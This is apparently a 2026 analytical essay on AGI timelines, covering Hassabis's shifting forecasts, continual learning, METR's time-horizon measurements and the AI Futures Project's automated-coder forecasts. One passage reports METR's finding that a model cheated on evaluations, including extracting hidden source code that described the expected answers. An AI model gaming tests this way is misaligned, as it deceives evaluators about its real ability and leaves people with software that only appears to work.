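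Greenblatt estimates that a brain does about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computing in a lifetime. In 2025 he expected companies to soon use 10^27 FLOP for a single training run, which is more than 3,000 times as much. If a model could learn as efficiently as the best people with no more computing than a brain uses, companies could produce vastly superhuman AI almost at once. He therefore expects AI to automate AI research before it learns this efficiently.

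Patel worked with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, on a study that compared public training datasets from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) reports that the data explained more of the progress than the designs did, mainly because researchers had become better at filtering text and generating it artificially. These methods help with knowledge that many people share, because someone can prepare the material in advance. They help much less with what a model has to learn from one firm's untidy records, and Bouchard's objection remains strong there.

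### Hassabis's list and his dates

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has often named continual learning among the things AI still lacks. He ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he gave up its daily management and, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), became chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. He has moved his forecast for AGI both earlier and later.

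| When he spoke | Forecast | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 or 2029 |

The earliest forecast comes from *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) traces most of the later ones. Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* in October that he was "updating nearer and nearer." His forecasts did move nearer during 2026, but the new dates fall within the range he gave at the start of 2025.

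His list of missing abilities changed much less. In January 2025 he named reasoning, planning, long-term memory and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses. He later added continual learning and world models, meaning a general ability to predict how the real world behaves. In Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026), he says that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" and that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs. That April he still listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning. 鉅亨網's *2030年AGI倒數計時？* reports that in May he thought memory, long-term planning and an understanding of the physical world still required real advances.

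The reports give little evidence for the earlier dates. Tom's Guide attributes Hassabis's growing confidence partly to progress with agents, which he called a practice run for AGI. In May he said that 2030 matched the 20-year plan DeepMind had made in 2010, but that is no reason to think the plan will succeed. He acknowledged that he sometimes used urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. He may have seen unpublished results at Google, but none of these reports mentions a breakthrough in continual learning. Agents can now do longer tasks without continual learning, so he may consider it less of an obstacle than he did before.

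A change of definition could also explain part of the shift. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis's definition of AGI required matching the creativity of Einstein and Picasso and the physical skill of elite athletes, and he said current systems were "nowhere near" it. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports an October definition that covers only cognitive abilities. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), Gary Marcus contrasts the January forecast with one Hassabis made within months that put AGI much sooner. Marcus sides with the January forecast and expects no AGI this decade.

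*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* proposes asking people to forecast each missing ability separately, and says this would usually produce later dates. One breakthrough might supply both memory and continual learning, so multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent would repeat a mistake that critics saw in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast. Separate forecasts would still be useful for showing which ability Hassabis had become more hopeful about.

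### Whether anyone can forecast it

In *Continual Learning*, the researcher Christian Henning argues that if AGI requires continual learning and nobody understands how to achieve it, any confident date for AGI is an illusion. Forecasters can extrapolate from past progress in language, vision and reasoning, he says, but not in continual learning, because models scored zero for memory storage. He adds that memory alone would not amount to continual learning, since a bookkeeper could keep perfect notes and never get better at spotting bad claims.

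Greenblatt thinks that existing methods differ from human learning mainly in degree. People learn at work by noticing or being told that something went well or badly, and then adjusting. Reinforcement learning can follow the same pattern. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but both abilities have been improving. In another reply to Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project described a makeshift solution in which developers could train a model further every week, and later every day, on more and more data from real jobs. He gave a 50% chance of flexible learning of this kind by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date.

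If Greenblatt is right, the ability may be improving even though the score is still zero, just as a swimmer who improves from 10 metres to 40 still fails a 50-metre test. Tests that compare an agent with and without its memory could reveal such progress and let forecasters plot it over time.

Henning makes a good case against narrow ranges such as 2028 to 2029, but calling a forecast impossible goes too far. Someone with no trend to extrapolate can still give a wide range of dates based on how long similar problems took. Patel points out that OpenAI took two years to get from GPT-4 to its first reasoning model, even though the idea behind it, training on problems with checkable answers, looks simple in retrospect. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He expected it to arrive gradually, with a weak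 early version probably in 2026.

### Patel's change of view

At that time, developers were paying for special training to teach models skills such as using a web browser or Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces Patel's argument that this training was pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not close if they wouldn't.

In October 2026, however, he said that systems matching people "across all cognitive domains" were a couple of years away, as Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) reports. In November he predicted that by 2030 AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. After the October remark and just before the November prediction, the research organisation METR published evidence that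 AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

Patel still does not think models can learn like employees. He said that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a small set of famous problems in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor." However, he now expects AI to become very good at AI research first, and then to help discover the missing way of learning. This avoids his dilemma, because special training could produce an AI that can do AI research but cannot learn other jobs, and that AI could develop a successor that can.

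Patel's main reason is that AI research, like mathematics, offers many results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text that its developers kept out of training. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his comparison with mathematics, where models went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to the prize problem in about three years. He thinks AI researchers could make about six years' worth of progress, as much as between GPT-3 and GPT-6, in one year. Buntz, in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, quotes him as saying that AI as good as the best human researchers is at most a couple of years away.

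Kokotajlo had made essentially the same argument to Patel in June 2025. Kokotajlo expected AI to speed up research so much that an advance that seemed likely in 2032 would arrive within a year of AI taking over the coding. Patel's new forecast therefore depends much less on how hard continual learning would be for human researchers to solve, and much more on how soon AI can do the research.

Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answered, objected that defining a good measure is most of the work, because developers have to turn a vague goal into something a computer can score without letting the model cheat. Patel replied that plenty of general measures exist, such as how quickly a system masters a new video game, and that good learning methods tend to work on tasks other than the one they were designed for. The transformer, for example, was invented for translation but proved useful for many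 other tasks.

The reply is persuasive for abilities that researchers can test quickly, but less so for learning on the job. To find out whether a model understands a firm after six months as well as a person would, researchers need six months at a firm or a simulation good enough to replace it. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra told Patel that if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036, the most likely technical reasons would be unsolved continual learning and skills that never carried over from practice environments to real life. He thought such a delay unlikely. John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, added that a model which writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because the model's weaker abilities slow the work.

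The new order of events would also affect how much warning people get. In 2025 Patel expected companies to release early, faulty versions of continual learning, so the public would see it coming. An AI that does research, by contrast, could do most of its work inside the company that built it. If Patel is right that general ability would follow within about a year, a bookkeeper might notice little change in her job until shortly before AI could do all of it.

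## Extending the trend in the length of tasks AI can do

Patel's revised forecast depends on how soon AI can do AI research by itself. Many forecasters judge this by the time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons have grown so regularly that forecasters can extend the trend to estimate when AI will complete a month's work, and the AI Futures Project uses the trend in a larger forecasting model. Calculating that date is much easier than predicting what AI with a one-month horizon could do outside METR's tests.

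### How METR measures the horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks that range from a few seconds' work to more than a day's. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that 66 tasks in the original collection were single steps in a programmer's job that took 1 to 30 seconds. Some of the hardest were research problems on which most experts could make progress in eight hours. The 228 tasks in the current collection, Time Horizon 1.1, are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark all of them.

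METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so if one needs an hour and the other needs four, the task has a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

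Next, METR runs each model six times on every task. The time a model takes doesn't affect its horizon, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR uses human time only to measure difficulty, and it seems to be a good measure, since METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that it strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

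METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results to estimate the probability of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original tasks. On a logistic curve through those two points, the odds of success (successes per failure) fall by about a third each time the task length doubles.

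| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour 12 minutes | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 0.67 to 1 | 40% |

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and fitting a straight line. For example, GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 61 times GPT-4's, which is nearly six doublings in the 29 months between their releases, or one every five months.

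### The series and its doubling times

The first four horizons below come from the January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1 by METR (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
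| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | at least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR corrected a statistical mistake that March, so its current values differ somewhat. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the task length for GPT-5 at about three hours.

The doubling time depends on where the line starts and on which tasks METR includes.

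| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR kept its original estimates for the oldest models. Forecasters often use a doubling time of four months, which is close to the figure since 2023, or seven months, the figure since 2019.

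*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributes the recent pace of growth to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. A company can easily increase its reinforcement learning budget tenfold while that budget is small, but when it makes up much of the total, it can't grow much faster than the total does.

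Some evidence also suggests that progress is accelerating. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of that share. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the speedup. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The estimate also covers only well-defined tasks that are easy to check.

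### Measurements above 16 hours

METR can measure a model's horizon accurately only if the model fails enough of the longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR could say little about the upper limit of its horizon. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's interval for the model's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, which spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

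METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 that take at least eight hours and estimated the rest.

METR has since looked for other ways to test the strongest models. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a contest in AI research and a set of arguments to assess. In November it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection, as well as more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time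 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. This is good evidence that the trend did not stop at 16 hours, at least for work that a computer can check.

### From 16 hours to a working month

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. That is 10.4 times the 16-hour horizon METR estimated for Claude Mythos Preview, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times. This takes 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 24 months if it doubles every seven. Counting from May 2026, when METR added the model to its chart, AI would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by July 2027 or May 2028. At the fastest rate, a doubling every 89 days, it would do so by March 2027. All these dates could be somewhat too late, because 16 hours was a minimum.

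The calculation assumes that the trend continues, which is plausible over so few doublings. METR compared several shapes of curve for models up to March 2025 and found that steady exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It saw no sign of growth levelling off. But METR points out that a trend that will level off later can look exponential at first. The fit is therefore little help in predicting a slowdown.

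Forecasting human-level AI from these dates also requires choosing which horizon corresponds to human level. A month is a convenient choice, but nobody has shown that it is the right one. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. Much of a bookkeeper's month consists of short, separate jobs like these. A model with a horizon of a day might do each of them and still be a poor bookkeeper if it could not learn on the job.

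People also fail at long tasks. METR bases its task lengths only on people who succeeded, but *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with everyone METR tested, including those who failed. Suppose skilled people complete 40% of month-long tasks within the allowed time. A model that completes 50% would already outperform them, and might have overtaken them on shorter tasks. A fair comparison would give both the same tasks and time limit, and find where the model's success rate passes the human one. By this measure, human level on METR's tasks could be closer than the one-month mark suggests, though the differences between those tasks and a job would remain.

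### Reliability

A 50% success rate would be too low for most contract work. Requiring 80% success greatly shortens the horizon because a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. On the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, a task must become more than ten times as long for the chance of success to fall from 80% to 50%.

Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours. Reaching a working month would take another 5.4 doublings, or 22 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 38 months if it doubles every seven. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% therefore delays the forecast by 8 to 14 months.

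*Where's my ten minute AGI* notes that real tasks often need an even higher success rate, of at least 95%. If the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 kept its shape, the model's 95% horizon would be about two minutes. That is probably too low, because the curve is a rough fit and even the models of early 2025 completed nearly all of the shortest tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot.

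METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that there are no data at 95% or 99% reliability to show this. Claude Opus 4.5 gives his objection some support, because it shows that a model can become capable of much longer tasks without becoming more dependable on short ones. It set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models.

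Repeated attempts at a task have limited benefit. In METR's tests of GPT-5 on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. A user could improve the results on the remaining third by running the model several times and keeping the best answer, but on the tasks it always failed, more attempts would add to the cost without improving the results.

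Cheating makes reliability harder to measure. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon |
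|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

R&D World reports these figures and METR's judgement that none is a robust measurement. The highest is 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which is more than the number of doublings between 16 hours and a working month. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving out the cheating attempts gives such a wide interval because it also removes much of the evidence from the most informative tasks.

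The lowest figure may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if it had found no shortcut. But that figure is the best guide to the model's usefulness, because a firm that needs working software gains nothing from a program that only passes the tests. METR also did not think the model was far ahead of its rivals, which is another reason 270 hours is hard to believe.

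### How METR's tasks differ from ordinary work

METR writes its tasks so that a newcomer can start at once and a computer can mark the result. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that performance on such artificial tasks is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace office workers. METR's original paper, which he quotes, acknowledges that none of the tasks requires a model to coordinate or compete with others, few require it to use a limited resource efficiently, and in very few does a mistake have severe consequences. In an office, by contrast, the goal may change halfway through a job, and colleagues may disagree about whether the work is any good.

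Witkin is right that the horizon isn't a forecast of job losses, but "almost nothing" is too strong. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons were very different. It also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. The trend is probably some evidence of the direction of progress in other work, but a 16-hour horizon in programming could correspond to a much shorter one elsewhere.

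METR's timings also come from people who are new to the project. Someone who already knows the code might finish up to ten times faster. At ten times faster, a 167-hour task on METR's scale is about 17 hours' work for an experienced employee. To do a month of that employee's work, a model would need a horizon of 1,670 hours, which would take another 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 23 months.

The November update tested judgement more directly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Judgement may still improve more slowly than programming ability, because its results are much harder to check.

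### Task records from OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish how often AI succeeds at the tasks their own researchers give it, so METR's tasks can be compared with real ones. In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these records in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that forecasts based on the time horizon are badly misleading. He estimated the 80% horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

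Those estimates use a rule of thumb to convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results, into 80% horizons. Among the models METR tested, an extra five points went with a doubling of the horizon. Nobody knows whether the rule still holds for stronger models, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. But the conversion can't explain the whole gap, because METR's own tests measured a horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

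Unfamiliarity with the project could explain much of the gap. If an experienced employee is ten times as fast as METR's contractors, the remaining difference is about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. But ten is the upper end of the estimates, and Naam considers the gap too large for unfamiliarity to explain.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for assignments of two lengths, where success means the agent finished without human help. The two lower rows of this table are rough estimates based on those rates. They use the same kind of curve as METR and treat the assignments as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

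| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The calculation gives 16 minutes without any adjustment, whereas Naam got 16 minutes by adjusting a lower figure upward. The exact match is partly luck, because the calculation extrapolates the curve far below two hours. If agents had completed 32% of the longer assignments in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. But the estimate supports Naam's claim that the horizon is a matter of minutes.

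Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible assignments and the agents' tools sometimes fail. This makes the comparison fairer, since METR tries to remove confusing or faulty tasks from its collection. The adjustment is unlikely to change the conclusion. If 5% of OpenAI's assignments were impossible, the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 to about 21 minutes, and if 10% were, to about 26 minutes. The horizon would reach nine hours only if more than half of the four-to-eight-hour assignments were impossible.

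Other features of the data are harder to correct for. METR timed people on most of its tasks, but OpenAI only estimated how long its assignments would take a person. A researcher might also step in to save time when the agent would eventually have succeeded. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers choose to delegate may explain part of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

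Success rates also varied widely by type of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of assignments to build environments for training and testing models and 25% of assignments to write code for running them. Coding is supposed to be what these agents do best, so the 25% figure suggests that working inside a large existing system is much harder than completing a self-contained programming task.

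An agent that often fails can still be very useful. In an OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. But the same researchers still supplied most of the main ideas. Those who worked on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. Some said they developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, together with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

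At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. Few firms could afford to use agents on that scale.

### Whether growth will close the gap

The usual reply to Naam is that exponential growth soon makes up for a fixed gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at a four-month doubling time and 35 months at seven. Naam points out that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. If horizons on real work double as quickly as horizons on benchmarks, they will reach any given length about 20 months later at the four-month rate, and a forecaster can make the predicted date that much later.

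The reply fails if horizons grow more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. Suppose the benchmark horizon doubles every four months and the real-work horizon every twelve. In a year, the first grows eightfold and the second twofold, so a 33-fold gap becomes a 132-fold gap. The real-work horizon would take about five years to reach the current length of the benchmark horizon, and by then the benchmark horizon would be far longer.

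Naam reports that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the original AI 2027 forecast would predict. Four months is a short period, though, and Google's data can't show growth because the company published figures for only one period.

OpenAI's success rates for March and October imply that the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months. It doubled every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. The implied 80% horizon grew much more slowly, doubling about every 19 months. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern on METR's tasks, managing longer tasks but being no more dependable on short ones. The slower rate is very uncertain, because if success on the longer assignments in October had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have doubled about every six months.

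That uncertainty matters enormously for the date. The following table extends the implied horizons from October 2026 to 167 hours of real work.

| Success rate | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Date for a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 hours | 5 months | mid-2029 |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 4 months | late 2029 |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 7 months | early 2032 |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

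None of these dates is by itself a forecast of human-level AI. An 80% horizon of a month on OpenAI's measure may be a higher standard than most people could meet, because the agent fails a task if anyone has to help it. Human researchers often ask colleagues for help, and few would finish four out of five month-long projects without it.

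## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

Extending the trend in time horizons leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, which is central to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The group became widely known in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its programming at the start of 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year.

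In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggests reading it as an 80th-percentile fast outcome, with about a 20% chance that events would move at least that fast, rather than as the authors' central forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, moved his median from 2027 to 2028 while working on the scenario but still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. The median can fall after the most likely year if, for example, someone gives a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 25% to 2027 and 20% to 2028, because the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2028.

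### The three milestones

The group's current forecasts cover three levels of ability, so a reader can easily misinterpret a revision by comparing an old date for one level with a new date for another.

| Milestone | Definition | What people would still do better |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | Deciding what research to do |
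| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Possibly many jobs outside AI research |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks | Physical work |

The 2025 scenario used a more demanding version of the first milestone, the "superhuman coder." In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a company reaches this milestone when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A company with 200 researchers could run 6,000 of these agents, which would do the work of 180,000 people as good as its best coder.

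Only the third milestone guarantees human-level AI in software. A superhuman AI researcher might be unable to keep a building firm's books, but AI 2027 forecasts that it would develop a successor that could. Patel's change of view is based on the same expectation.

### The feedback loop

The AI Futures Model, which the group published around the start of 2026, simulates an AI company's research as a loop. People and AI agents write code for experiments, which run on the company's chips. The results lead to better algorithms, which increase effective compute and so produce a more capable model. That model takes over more of the coding and, later, more of the decisions about what to try next. In August 2026 the group added a delay, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms. The delay makes the fastest speedups less likely.

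Whether such a loop leads to an explosion depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI at first makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be with people alone, and AI's contribution, the 0.7, doubles after each step of progress. Suppose the first step would take people six months without AI. In the third column below, every step needs the same amount of work, while in the last column each step needs twice as much as the one before.

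| Step | Speed | Time, equal steps | Time, each step twice as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 times | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 2 | 2.4 times | 2.5 months | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.8 times | 1.6 months | 6.3 months |
| 4 | 6.6 times | 0.9 months | 7.3 months |
| Total | | 8.5 months | 22 months |

If the steps are equally hard, each takes less time than the last, and the company makes two years of ordinary progress in under nine months. If each step is twice as hard as the one before, each takes longer than the last, even though AI contributes eight times as much by the fourth step. The forecasts for 2027 therefore depend both on how much AI helps today and on how soon the easy improvements run out.

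### Why research taste matters

Once AI can write all the code, the shortage of chips for running experiments becomes more serious. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month and five of them are useful. If its agents write the code instantly, it can still run only 100. But if it chooses the experiments better, 20 might be useful, and it would learn four times as much from the same chips. The skill of choosing experiments well, called research taste, is the main thing that separates an automated coder from a superhuman AI researcher.

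In the AI Futures Project's August update, the forecasters' median estimates put the value of the best researcher's taste at between 4 and 4.35 times that of a typical researcher's. The model extends this pattern to AI with better taste than any person. If the best researcher is about three standard deviations above the median, each further three standard deviations multiplies the value by about four again, so the taste of an AI nine standard deviations above the median would be worth 4^3, or 64, times a typical researcher's. Nobody has observed taste like that, and there may be a limit to how well anyone can predict an experiment's result without running it.

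AI's current level of taste is also hard to judge. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 was as good as "expert humans" on a set of tasks with checkable answers. After seeing these results, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, raised by about a tenth his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves.

However, OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea in the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, and METR's staff found that none of the models' designs for new AI tests were useful. Success on questions with checkable answers may therefore be a poor guide to whether a model can choose a good research programme.

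### Three ways to anchor the model

To forecast a date, the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder would require. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates this in three ways: from the time horizon, the speedup AI gives programmers, and the revenue of AI companies.

The original method, which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* also used, extends the trend in METR's time horizon until it reaches a length that seems long enough for an automated coder. Its main weakness is again the choice of that length, and the forecasters doubt that any finite length would be enough. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon should come faster than the last.

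The second method, which the authors prefer, starts with the speedup that AI gives programmers. A speedup of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated in August that programmers at AI companies worked twice as fast with AI, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with other inputs.

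| Speedup in August 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | 5 months | April 2030 |
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 times | 5 months | September 2027 |

An automated coder is easier to define by its speedup than by its time horizon, but the current speedup is hard to measure. The lowest value in the table comes from a METR (2026) experiment that timed open-source programmers with and without AI. In early 2025, tasks took them 19% longer with AI. In a later round, tasks took 18% less time for returning programmers and 4% less for new recruits, a speedup of 1.04. The confidence intervals for both later estimates included no effect. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because programmers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do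 without it.

The highest value comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who reported a fourfold speedup in April 2026, compared with 1.25 times seven months earlier. Such estimates are unreliable, as METR's earlier study found. The growth between the two figures is also doubtful, because the 1.25 figure is a median for 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean.

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to estimate productivity gains from the amount of code merged instead of from self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. That condition may well not hold, since AI can write long-winded code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

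The third method uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. And the forecaster has to guess how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder.

The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he found encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods share the rest of the model and the same person chose the inputs for all three. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had seen the simplified speedup model's results. They accept that they may have favoured inputs that fitted their existing views.

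### Revisions from April to November 2026

The following dates are medians for the automated coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

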